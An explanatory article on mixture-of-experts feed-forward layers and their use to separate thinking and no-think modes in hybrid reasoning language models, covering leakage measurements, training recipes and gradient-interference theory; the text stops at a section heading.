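# Separating behaviours in a transformer with expert feed-forward layers

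## How a feed-forward layer is turned into several experts

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of near-identical blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between the words of a text, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms each word's representation separately. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every word passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts transformer has several feed-forward layers (the experts) side by side in a block and runs only one or a few of them on each input.

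Engineers mostly use experts to make models bigger without making them slower, but some use them to keep behaviours apart. For example, a language model that can either reason at length or answer immediately can have a separate set of feed-forward weights for each style, so that training in one style disturbs the other less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Path-Lock Expert*. Every block has two experts, and a marker in the user's prompt determines which one is used.

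### Inside a transformer block

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding. In Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters that Wang and colleagues used in their experiments, this vector is a list of 2,560 numbers. The vector then passes through 36 blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it.

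Write $x$ for one token's vector as it arrives at a block. The block performs two additions:

$$a = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x' = a + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{Norm}(a)).$$

Norm, short for normalisation, rescales a vector to keep its numbers in a workable range. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) calls rescaling before each layer pre-normalisation. Attention compares the token's vector with those of the tokens before it and adds in a weighted mix of information from them. FFN is the feed-forward layer, also known as the MLP, and it processes each token's vector separately. After the last block, an output head turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

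The feed-forward layer processes each token independently, so two tokens in the same sentence can go through different feed-forward layers without any change to the rest of the block.

The layer itself was once two matrices with a simple threshold function between them. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions with a third matrix that acts as a gate. One of these, SwiGLU, remains the most widely adopted gated layer in large language models according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among its users. Its formula is

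$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}.$$

In Qwen3-4B, $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$ each widen the 2,560 numbers to 9,728. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, so the gate controls how much of each of the 9,728 entries gets through. $W_{\text{down}}$ then brings the result back to 2,560 numbers. Shazeer found that SwiGLU predicted missing text a little better than the ungated layer at equal size and computation (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677, where lower is better), but offered no theory of why. The three matrices contain everything the layer has learned, and an expert is another set of these three matrices.

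### What a training step changes

In training, the model predicts the next token of some text, and the loss measures how badly it did: it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, which holds one number per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The update moves every weight a small step the other way,

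$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. (Real training averages over many texts at a time and uses fancier step rules, but neither affects the point here.)

A single token of training text changes nearly all of the 25 million weights in $W_{\text{down}}$. The gradient for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is $h_i\delta_j$, where $h$ is the widened vector that enters the matrix and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Almost none of these products are zero, because SiLU almost never outputs exactly zero. The token also changes nearly all the weights in the other two matrices.

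A dense model therefore cannot reserve weights for one kind of example. A ten-page worked solution and a one-line answer both adjust the same weights in every block. In a lecture on *Mixtures of Experts*, Hinton put such models at the global end of a spectrum, where "each parameter depends on all the data", and models that only store their training cases at the other end. Sharing weights is often useful, because what a model learns from one text helps with the next, but it causes interference when two kinds of example push the same weights in opposing directions.

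### Several experts in place of one

Now give the block $N$ feed-forward layers, $E_1$ to $E_N$, all of the same shape and each with its own three matrices. Something has to decide which of them to run, and that is the router. In the usual design, which Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, credit to a 2017 paper by Shazeer and others, the router is one small trainable matrix $W_r$. Multiplying it by the token's vector gives a score for each expert, $h(x) = W_r x$. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, the $k$ experts with the highest weights run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

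$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h(x)_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h(x)_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

with $\mathcal{T}$ the set of the $k$ chosen experts. The sum $y$ goes into the residual stream where the output of the single layer went before.

Mixtral, the open model that Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe, has eight experts in every block and runs two per token. It discards the six lowest scores first and applies the softmax afterwards, so the two remaining weights always sum to one. That looks like a detail, and with two experts it more or less is. With $k = 1$ it matters: the lone survivor gets a weight of exactly 1 whatever its score was, no gradient reaches the router, and the router cannot learn. (A router that follows a fixed rule has nothing to learn, so there a weight of exactly 1 is harmless.)

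An expert outside $\mathcal{T}$ contributes nothing to $y$, so its weights do not affect the loss for that token and their gradient is zero. This helps separate behaviours because, if reasoning examples always go through one expert and direct answers always through another, neither kind of example updates the feed-forward weights used by the other.

Only those weights are private, though. The model keeps a single copy of the embedding, the attention matrices, the normalisation and the output head, and every example updates them whichever expert it uses. Some designs also share some of the feed-forward layers. Fedus and colleagues report that the most common practice was to put experts in every other block and leave the others dense, while Mixtral and Path-Lock Expert have experts in every block. In both arrangements, an expert's input comes from attention layers that all behaviours have trained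 together, so one behaviour can still affect another through those layers. How much of the interference passes through the shared weights depends on the system and has to be measured.

### Choosing the expert

A designer has two decisions to make about the router, and they are independent of each other.

One choice is whether to train the router. In learned routing, which the formula above describes, the router trains together with the experts, and no one fixes in advance what each expert is for. This needs no labels and can find divisions that the designers did not think of. The divisions it finds depend on the router's input. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, trained small networks of this kind to recognise vowels. With only the sound frequencies as input, the router tended to group the vowels by tongue position. When it also received the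 speaker's identity, it grouped the recordings roughly into men, women and children. The learned division may not be the one a developer wanted, and learned routers usually need an extra loss term to stop a few experts from taking most of the tokens.

Deterministic routing instead selects the expert by looking up a label that already exists, such as a control token in the prompt or the domain tag of a document. The layer's output is $y = E_r(x)$, where $r$ is the index of the expert assigned to that label. There are no router weights to train, but someone has to supply the label, and if it is wrong, the input goes to the wrong expert and nothing corrects the error.

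The other decision is how often to choose experts. Token-level routing makes a new choice for each token in each block, so the tokens of a single sentence can pass through many combinations of experts. Mixtral, which selects two of eight experts, has 28 possible pairs per block. Sequence-level routing chooses once for the whole prompt and response. In Path-Lock Expert, the last control token in the prompt determines the choice for all blocks and for every token the model generates. A fixed rule can also work token by token, for instance by sending image tokens to one expert and text tokens to another.

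### Starting from a trained model

Upcycling builds the experts by copying the feed-forward weights of a trained dense model, so people who want to separate two behaviours don't have to train a large model from scratch, which few of them can afford. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as a way to reuse training that had already been paid for. After further training with about half the compute of the original run, the upcycled language and vision models clearly outperformed the dense models they came from.

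Upcycling has drawbacks as a way to build the best possible large model. *OLMoE* (2024) compared an upcycled version of a one-billion-parameter model with a mixture of experts trained from scratch, and its developers decided against upcycling for their own model. An upcycled model inherits design choices from the dense one, and starting from weights that already suit a dense model may limit how far the experts can develop. These drawbacks matter much less to someone who wants to change how an existing model behaves, since they want to keep what the model can already do.

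The copies start out identical. If one expert runs with a weight of 1, the new model at first computes exactly what the old one did, whichever copy the router picks. If the softmax is taken over all $N$ experts, the weights of the chosen ones sum to less than one and the layer's output shrinks. The copies diverge only as they receive different training examples, which happens from the first step when deterministic routing assigns examples to experts by label.

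### What a second expert costs

The configuration of Qwen3-4B on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, lists the dimensions needed to count its parameters by hand. The model has 36 blocks, a vector width of 2,560 and a feed-forward inner width of 9,728. Attention uses 32 query heads, 8 key heads and 8 value heads of 128 numbers each, which gives the total widths of 4,096 for queries and 1,024 each for keys and values used below. The vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, and the output head reuses the embedding table.

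| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | 3 × 2,560 × 9,728 × 36 | 2.69 billion |
| Attention | 2,560 × (4,096 + 1,024 + 1,024 + 4,096) × 36 | 0.94 billion |
| Embedding and output head | 151,936 × 2,560 | 0.39 billion |
| Total | | 4.02 billion |

Normalisation adds about 0.2 million parameters, too few to show. Feed-forward weights make up two thirds of the model. Adding a second expert to every block adds another 2.69 billion parameters, for a total of 6.71 billion. That is 1.67 times the dense model, the same ratio that Wang and colleagues give. At two bytes per parameter, storage rises from about 8 gigabytes to 13.4.

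Computation per token does not change, because each token still passes through one set of three matrices per block while the other set stays unused in memory. Two complete models, one per behaviour, would have 8.04 billion parameters, so sharing everything outside the feed-forward layers saves 1.33 billion. Wang and colleagues give the saving as 33%, which is the share of a single model's parameters. It is about a sixth of the parameters in two complete models.

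### Capacity and separation

Most mixture-of-experts models are built to store many more parameters than they use on any one token. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the architecture as a way to separate a model's size from the computation needed to run it. Mixtral, for example, stores 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. Jiang and colleagues found that it matched or beat Llama 2 70B, a dense model that uses about five times as many parameters per token, on almost all of their benchmarks. For this purpose, it doesn't matter what any particular expert does, as long as the whole model predicts well and the work is spread evenly over the hardware.

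When the purpose is to separate behaviours, a good benchmark average is little evidence of success. The relevant tests are whether the direct-answer mode answers directly, and whether each mode does as well as a specialist, a separate model trained only on that mode's data. For a model with removable knowledge, the test is what it can still do after the expert holding that knowledge is removed. The experts also don't need equal loads. If nine in ten requests call for a short answer, one expert can do nine tenths of the work.

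This second purpose is older. In 1991, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, proposed separate expert networks because a single network trained on different subtasks suffers "strong interference effects that lead to slow learning and poor generalization". Jacobs and Jordan tested the idea in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* on two tasks, naming an object on a simulated retina and locating it. They trained the router, but its only input was a label for the current task, and in every run it assigned the two tasks to different experts.

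## One dense model trained to answer with and without reasoning

Hybrid-thinking models are a modern case of two tasks sharing one network. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of reasoning, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. In no-think mode, it should answer directly. With both modes in one model, the developer doesn't have to run two, and users can save the slow, expensive mode for hard questions. But in a dense model, the no-think mode tends to take on behaviours from the thinking mode. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* and tried to reduce it by changing only the training. Several of them later built Path-Lock Expert.

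### How the switch works

Users choose the mode with a control token, a short flag in the prompt. A dense model has no separate component for this flag. It learns to follow the flag from training examples with and without reasoning, each with the matching flag. In Qwen3, every response opens with a marked-off block, which holds the reasoning in thinking mode and is empty in no-think mode. The software that prepares the prompt can insert the empty block, so that the model starts with the answer.

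Qwen3's developers first trained the larger models to reason, using worked examples and then reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of reasoned and direct answers, and finished with reinforcement learning on general tasks. After this training, Qwen3-32B scored 98.9 on the developers' own test of whether a model follows flags that change during a conversation.

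A model can leave the thinking block empty and still reason in its answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B in no-think mode began a step-by-step solution to a geometry problem, broke off with "Wait", wrote that its work was incorrect, and still gave the wrong answer. It solved the problem in thinking mode.

### Measuring reasoning leakage

The simplest way to measure leakage is to count reflective words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Wang and colleagues counted them in the answers of Qwen3-8B and of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size with no thinking mode. The questions came from the benchmarks MATH500 (500 competition problems), AIME24 (30 harder problems from a 2024 American mathematics examination) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

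| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, no-think | Qwen3-8B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500: accuracy | 59.9% | 82.9% | 92.8% |
| MATH500: average tokens | 703 | 958 | 4,384 |
| MATH500: reflective words | 0 | 646 | 83,703 |
| AIME24: accuracy | 6.7% | 24.0% | 63.3% |
| AIME24: average tokens | 1,729 | 4,062 | 11,395 |
| AIME24: reflective words | 0 | 184 | 12,184 |
| GPQA: accuracy | 30.2% | 47.9% | 59.1% |
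| GPQA: average tokens | 775 | 1,365 | 7,451 |
| GPQA: reflective words | 0 | 616 | 66,152 |

The word counts are totals over all answers, so they look larger than they are. The MATH500 accuracies are all multiples of 1/5,000, which implies ten answers to each problem. If so, the no-think mode produced about one reflective word for every eight answers, against about 17 per answer in thinking mode. The counts are also noisy. A second evaluation in the same paper found 113 reflective words on MATH500 and 24 on AIME24. Length is the more striking sign on AIME24, where no-think answers were more than twice as long as the older model's.

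A word count could pick up a verbal habit rather than reasoning, so Wang and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, sort the responses of three Qwen3 models into no reasoning, implicit reasoning (an empty block, but reasoning in the visible answer) and explicit reasoning (inside the block). GPT-OSS-20B put 92–100% of no-think responses in the implicit category. This result is less damning than it looks, because the category includes any visible chain of reasoning and the example prompt in the paper tells the model to reason step by step. An ordinary worked solution would probably qualify. The paper doesn't report this classification for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose responses might well have received the same label.

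Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, added a measure that needs neither a word list nor a judge's definition. Take a response $y$ of $n$ tokens and compute how much more probable each token is when the original model has the thinking-mode prompt than when it has the no-think prompt:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{P_{\text{think}}(t)}{P_{\text{no-think}}(t)}.$$

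Here $P_{\text{think}}(t)$ and $P_{\text{no-think}}(t)$ are the probabilities that the original model gives to token $t$ under each prompt, given the preceding tokens. A high score means the response resembles the model's own thinking. Zhu and colleagues then calculate how often a response outscores one of the original model's no-think answers. Those answers get 50% by construction, and the original model's thinking text gets 100%.

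### Training the modes separately and together

Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct come from different generations and differ in much more than the presence of a thinking mode. To isolate the effect of joint training, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one model, each on 80,000 examples built from a public set of maths problems. One copy saw only long reasoned answers, which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written. Another saw only short solutions. The third saw a mixture of the two in a ratio of 5 to 4. On MATH500 they performed as follows:

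| Training data | Thinking: accuracy | Thinking: tokens | No-think: accuracy | No-think: tokens | No-think: reflective words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | 86.7% | 4,341 | – | – | – |
| No-think only | – | – | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| Both | 86.1% | 4,539 | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |

Joint training hardly affected the thinking mode, but it made the no-think mode's answers seven times as long. Those answers contained about 13 reflective words each, compared with 21 in the same model's thinking mode. Some of the change might come from less training on short solutions, since the mixture contained fewer than half as many of them as the no-think-only data.

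Whether this counts as harm depends on what the user wants. The mode is broken for someone who pays by the token and wants quick answers, but it is 24 points better than the specialist for someone who wants correct ones. The gain probably comes from the leaked text, in which the model checks its steps and catches some of its mistakes, as it would in thinking mode.

The extra reasoning is an inefficient way to gain those points, though. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as released, scores 75.4% on MATH500 in another of the paper's evaluations, with 641 tokens per answer and no reflective words. The first table has it at 59.9%, and the paper does not explain the gap. A model can evidently be fairly accurate with short answers, and the specialist's 53.1% is a weak baseline for direct answering.

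The paper is inconsistent about two details of this experiment. According to the text, the three copies started from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, but a table caption lists the Instruct version. The starting model may matter a lot, because training the Instruct version on a mixture of the same size and ratio produced no-think answers of only 1,086 tokens and 63.2% accuracy. The paper also gives two results for the jointly trained model's no-think mode on AIME24. The main comparison lists 5% accuracy at 854 tokens, but the appendix gives the same figures for a differently trained model. Another appendix table, whose other entries match the jointly trained model, lists 23.3% at 5,744 tokens. The second result is probably the right one, in which case AIME24 shows the same pattern as MATH500, since the no-think specialist scored 2.3% at 583 tokens.

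### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Zhu and colleagues later tested directly whether no-think accuracy can come from borrowed reasoning. They gave released Qwen3 models further reinforcement learning in no-think mode only. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the average number of reflective words per response rose from 1.3 to 13. The new responses beat the old ones on the likelihood measure in 94% of comparisons.

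They then exaggerated the change by running the model with weights $W_0 + c\,\Delta W$ for values of $c$ above 1, where $W_0$ is the original weights and $\Delta W$ is the change made by training. At $c = 3$, 51% of no-think responses contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although the prompt had already closed it. The original model never wrote that marker in 1,260 no-think responses. Accuracy peaked at 72%, just below the original model's 74% in thinking mode. The training seems to have mostly pushed the model back towards something it could already do.

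Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, estimated how much of the accuracy gain from no-think training comes from thinking-mode behaviour. For each of three hybrid models, they computed the average difference between its residual-stream vectors in thinking mode and in no-think mode at one layer. Adding this difference while the original model answered in no-think mode recovered 92–110% of the accuracy gain from the best further training. They also took nine versions that had improved through no-think training and subtracted the shift each had acquired along this direction, which removed 42–79% of the accuracy gain. A shift of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect.

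Both experiments train one mode of a finished hybrid model further, so they don't reproduce the joint training in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. But they make the second interpretation of its results much more credible. A no-think mode that shares all its weights with a thinking mode can improve by reasoning more, and we can't tell that apart from better direct answering by benchmark score alone. Between a fifth and three fifths of the gain remained after the subtraction, and that part may be real improvement in direct answering.

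### Four changes to the training

Wang and colleagues tried four ways to shorten no-think answers without touching the architecture: using more data, taking the reasoned and direct answers from different questions, raising the share of direct answers, and training in two phases. In the two-phase version, the model first learns from reasoned answers alone and then from the mixture, much as the larger Qwen3 models did. These are the no-think results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500:

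| Change | Examples | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | 20,000 → 140,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| Different questions for each mode | 40,000 | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% |
| Different questions for each mode | 80,000 | 1,086 → 885 | 63.2% → 56.1% |
| Twice as many direct as reasoned answers | 80,000 | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
| Two phases | 80,000 | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2% → 51.9% |
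| Two phases | 140,000 | 776 → 586 | 63.9% → 63.6% |

All four shorten the answers, but some have drawbacks that Wang and colleagues play down in their summary. Using different questions barely affected accuracy with 40,000 examples, the case they highlight, but lowered it by six to seven points with 20,000 or 80,000. It also made almost no difference to the length of answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500. Two-phase training lowered no-think accuracy by 11 to 19 points until the data reached 140,000 examples.

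With the total fixed at 80,000 examples, adding direct answers leaves fewer reasoned ones to learn from, and accuracy in thinking mode falls. As the mixture went from two reasoned answers per direct answer to one reasoned answer per four direct ones, the Qwen model's thinking-mode accuracy on AIME24 fell from 31.3% to 20.6%, and Llama's fell from 19.3% to 5.3%. The loss was much smaller on the easier MATH500, about three points for the Qwen model.

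Adding data was the only change that did not obviously reduce accuracy on MATH500, but all the training data was mathematical, and the benefit carried over poorly to other subjects. On GPQA, going from 20,000 to 140,000 examples shortened no-think answers only from 5,503 to 4,583 tokens. The Instruct model used 977 tokens before any of this training.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the long reasoned examples produce large gradients that dominate mixed training, so the model learns the short style badly. Training in two phases would then help because the model can already reason when the second phase begins and only has to learn when to do it. They call this the Interference Hypothesis and say they have not tested it with a dedicated experiment. Their results fit it, but they measured only the model's outputs, not the gradients.

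### What the combined recipe leaves unsolved

The final recipe combines two of the four changes, more data and two phases. It keeps paired questions because using each question for only one mode would have shrunk the dataset. Compared with mixed training on 80,000 examples, it cut no-think answers on MATH500 from 1,086 to 586 tokens and reflective words from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63%. This comparison changes both the amount of data and the order of training, so it cannot separate their effects. More data alone shortens answers by 310 tokens, while two phases alone shorten them by 446 but lower accuracy, as the table above shows.

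The recipe does reduce reflective words, but the size of the drop is uncertain because a separate evaluation of the recipe counted 1,535 instead of 522. The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. The Instruct model that the recipe started from scored 75.4% with answers only slightly longer than the recipe's, so the no-think mode is about 12 points worse at direct answering than the model was before it was trained to reason. With Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the recipe removed nearly all reflective words, but the no-think mode again scored 12 points below the original.

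Results outside competition mathematics are worse. On MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of a broad multiple-choice exam, the recipe cut no-think answers from 2,014 to 957 tokens, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%. The Instruct model scored 66.3% with 427 tokens. The old mixture's 81.0% was close to the 84.7% it reached in thinking mode, so its "direct" answers had been mostly reasoning. The recipe removed much of that reasoning without replacing it with good direct answers. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the recipe's no-think answers averaged 736 tokens, against 17 for the Instruct model.

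In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang and colleagues accordingly warn that lower leakage alone does not guarantee a strong no-think mode.

### One model or two

The Qwen team, whose models supplied most of this evidence, introduced hybrid thinking with Qwen3 in April 2025, then dropped it for a while. In July the team announced that it would train separate Instruct and Thinking models "so we can get the best quality possible", as VentureBeat reported. The new Instruct version of the largest model improved from 75.2 to 83.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same general exam, and from 32.9 to 51.8 on a coding benchmark. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the split, because the team had also been revising its training data and nobody has published a hybrid model trained on the same new data for comparison.

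Junyang Lin, a former lead of the Qwen team, later gave two reasons for the decision in the essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. The first was that many business customers wanted cheap, predictable answers for bulk jobs such as labelling and rewriting, and had little use for a thinking mode. The second was that the two modes were hard to train together, which Lin attributes mainly to the data. Good instruct data trains a model to be brief and follow strict formats, while good thinking data trains it to explore alternatives at length, and a careless mixture produces a model that is "mediocre in both directions". Lin admits that the team did not get the balance entirely right. If Lin is right about the cause, separate feed-forward weights could reduce the conflict between the two kinds of data, but developers would still have to assemble good data for each mode.

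The split ended with Qwen3.5, released in 2026, which has both modes in one model again and thinks by default, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its successor, Qwen3.6, also thinks unless the user turns thinking off, and it has no levels in between, according to documentation from Doubleword, which hosts the model. Alibaba kept the weights of its November 2026 flagship private, as reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), so outside researchers cannot examine that model's internal vectors for leakage.

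Most other large developers also use one model. In September 2026, Liu and Honavar listed models from Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, DeepSeek and Kimi's developers among those that offer both modes from a single set of weights. OpenAI and Anthropic offer several levels of reasoning effort instead of an on-off switch. Lin also favours this approach and thinks a successful merger needs a smooth range of effort, ideally with the model choosing the level. A rule that picks one of two experts suits an on-off switch like Qwen3.6's, but it is less clear which expert should handle a request for medium effort.

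## Why two behaviours trained into the same weights interfere

Separate experts are worth their extra parameters only if sharing weights does harm. In an appendix to *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang and colleagues derive that harm for a dense model. Let $\beta$ be the feed-forward weights that both modes share. Let $L_0$ be the average loss on direct answers, $L_1$ the average loss on reasoned ones, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ their shares of the training data. The dense model minimises

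$$L_{\text{dense}}(\beta) = \pi_0 L_0(\beta) + \pi_1 L_1(\beta).$$

Harm here means a higher loss, which can occur without lower accuracy. A no-think mode that reasons at length assigns low probability to short answers, so its $L_0$ is high even if it gets more questions right.

### A single joint update

Write $g_0$ and $g_1$ for the gradients of the two losses. One training step moves the shared weights by $-\eta(\pi_0 g_0 + \pi_1 g_1)$. If the step is small, the change in $L_0$ is the dot product of $g_0$ with that move:

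$$\Delta L_0 \approx -\eta\left(\pi_0 |g_0|^2 + \pi_1\, g_0\cdot g_1\right).$$

The first term always lowers the loss on direct answers. The second raises it when the two gradients point in opposing directions, and it outweighs the first when

$$g_0 \cdot g_1 < -\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_1}|g_0|^2.$$

If $g_0 = (1, 0)$, $g_1 = (-3, 1)$ and the two modes have equal shares, the dot product is $-3$, which is below the threshold of $-1$. The weights move by $\eta(1, -0.5)$, which raises $L_0$ by $\eta$ and lowers $L_1$ by $3.5\eta$. The average loss falls, so a developer who watches only the average sees normal progress while direct answering gets worse. With a separate expert for each mode and the same step size, $L_0$ would fall by $0.5\eta$ and $L_1$ by $5\eta$.

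Opposing gradients alone are not enough to raise a loss. Dividing both sides by the lengths of the gradients turns the condition into one about the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_0, g_1) < -\frac{\pi_0 |g_0|}{\pi_1 |g_1|}.$$

A cosine is never below $-1$, so $L_0$ can rise only if the other behaviour has the larger weighted gradient, $\pi_1|g_1| > \pi_0|g_0|$. A mildly negative cosine usually just slows the decrease in $L_0$. If the gradients are perpendicular, neither behaviour affects the other, to first order.

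### Where the shared weights settle

To describe the end of training rather than one step, Wang and colleagues approximate each loss by a quadratic bowl around its own best weights $\beta_r^*$:

$$L_r(\beta) \approx L_r(\beta_r^*) + \tfrac12(\beta-\beta_r^*)^\top H_r(\beta-\beta_r^*).$$

The matrix $H_r$ is the curvature, which describes how steeply the loss climbs in each direction. The joint loss is lowest at

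$$\beta_{\text{dense}} = (\pi_0H_0+\pi_1H_1)^{-1}(\pi_0H_0\beta_0^*+\pi_1H_1\beta_1^*).$$

The shared weights that minimise the combined loss are an average of the two behaviours' optima, weighted by how common each behaviour is and how steeply its loss curves. Suppose there is a single weight, and direct answers are best when it is 0 and reasoned answers when it is 2. The excess loss of each behaviour is half its curvature times the squared distance of the weight from that behaviour's optimum.

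| Shares (direct, reasoned) | Curvatures (direct, reasoned) | Compromise | Excess loss, direct | Excess loss, reasoned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 3 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Two experts would take the values 0 and 2, and neither behaviour would have a penalty. In the second row, the flatter behaviour's penalty is three times the steeper one's, because moving away from the steeper optimum increases the penalty faster. The last row has the smallest average penalty of the three but the largest penalty for direct answering. An average over a mixed test set can therefore hide most of the damage to a rare behaviour.

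At the compromise, the two weighted gradients cancel exactly. If a dense model has finished training and its two behaviours still conflict, their gradients over the full data should therefore have a cosine of $-1$. Wang and colleagues measured neither the gradients nor the curvatures of their models, so the size of the conflict between thinking and no-think modes is unknown.

### Long answers count for more

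The shares in these formulas are fractions of examples, but much training software sums the loss over tokens. Each token then contributes a gradient term, so a reasoned answer with thousands of tokens contributes far more terms than a short answer.

The imbalance can be large. In one experiment in *Path-Lock Expert*, a specialist trained on reasoned answers averaged 10,390 tokens on MATH500, and one trained on direct answers averaged 358. If training examples had those lengths and there were equally many of each kind, direct answers would make up only about 3% of the tokens. In the one-weight example with equal curvatures, the compromise would move from 1 to 1.93, and the excess loss on direct answers would rise from 0.5 to 1.87. Such an imbalance would help to explain why, in the joint training in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, no-think answers became much longer while the thinking mode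 hardly changed.

Still, this argument is a heuristic, and the paper describes it as one. Gradients from different tokens partly cancel, so the total grows more slowly than the token count. Averaging the loss within each example before adding examples together is also a simpler remedy than a second expert. It restores equal shares, although the shared weights are still a compromise between two different optima. Separate experts remove the imbalance only from the feed-forward weights, and long answers still supply most of the gradient in the shared attention layers.

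### What the theory leaves open

Wang and colleagues prove that, with the rest of the network fixed, the best pair of experts fits the training data at least as well as the best single layer, because both experts could copy the single layer's weights. The same argument holds for any split of the data, even one between odd-numbered and even-numbered examples, so it doesn't show that reasoning and direct answering conflict. The proof also concerns the best possible weights, which training may not find.

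Nor does a better fit to the training data guarantee better answers to new questions. Each expert sees only part of the data, so its weights are noisier estimates of the ideal ones. Suppose that training finds each behaviour's best weight with a random error of variance $s^2$, and that the two optima are a distance $d$ apart. A separate weight has an expected squared error of $s^2$. A shared weight halfway between the two estimates has only half the variance, but it aims at a point $d/2$ away from each optimum. Sharing is better when

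$$\frac{s^2}{2} + \frac{d^2}{4} < s^2, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad d^2 < 2s^2.$$

So sharing helps when the behaviours are similar or data is scarce. More data shrinks $s^2$, and separation eventually wins unless the optima coincide.

A large network may also be able to learn both behaviours without a trade-off. For example, if a model has two weights, $u$ and $w$, with losses $L_0 = \tfrac12u^2$ and $L_1 = \tfrac12(w-2)^2$, then setting $u = 0$ and $w = 2$ minimises both. A real feed-forward layer could partly separate the modes in a similar way, without a router. Attention passes it information about the mode marker, so some of its gates could stay nearly shut in one mode and open in the other. *Path-Lock Expert* leaves this possibility out of its equations, which treat the marker as affecting the output only by selecting an expert.

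Some evidence suggests that interference is weaker in larger models. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) mixed occasional examples of a rare task into ordinary language-model training and identified the feed-forward neurons that carried out the task. On those neurons, it compared the gradient from ordinary text with the task's own direction. The cosine between them averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and almost exactly zero in one with a billion. The larger models also retained the task better between examples. The positive cosine in the smaller model means that unrelated text was moving the task's neurons along a direction that mattered to the task, although the one-step criterion requires the two directions to be opposed.

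### Removing the conflict from the update

Researchers had tried to deal with opposing gradients without adding weights. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad, which edits the gradients before each step. If two gradients have a negative cosine, PCGrad removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

$$g_0' = g_0 - \frac{g_0\cdot g_1}{|g_1|^2}\,g_1,$$

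and likewise for $g_1$. Otherwise it leaves them alone. In the example above, $g_0$ becomes $(0.1, 0.3)$ and $g_1$ becomes $(0, 1)$. Both losses now fall, but only by $0.05\eta$ and $0.5\eta$. Surgery protects direct answering at the price of most of the progress on reasoning, whereas separate experts would make ten times as much progress on each.

With more than two tasks, the result depends on the order of the projections. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad's convergence proof covers only two tasks and that the method needs a random order to work well, which suggests that deleting the opposing part isn't always right. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), later large-scale studies found that ordinary training matched methods like PCGrad once the researchers had tuned the weight of each task, so earlier gains may have come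 from poorly tuned baselines.

### How often gradients conflict in language models

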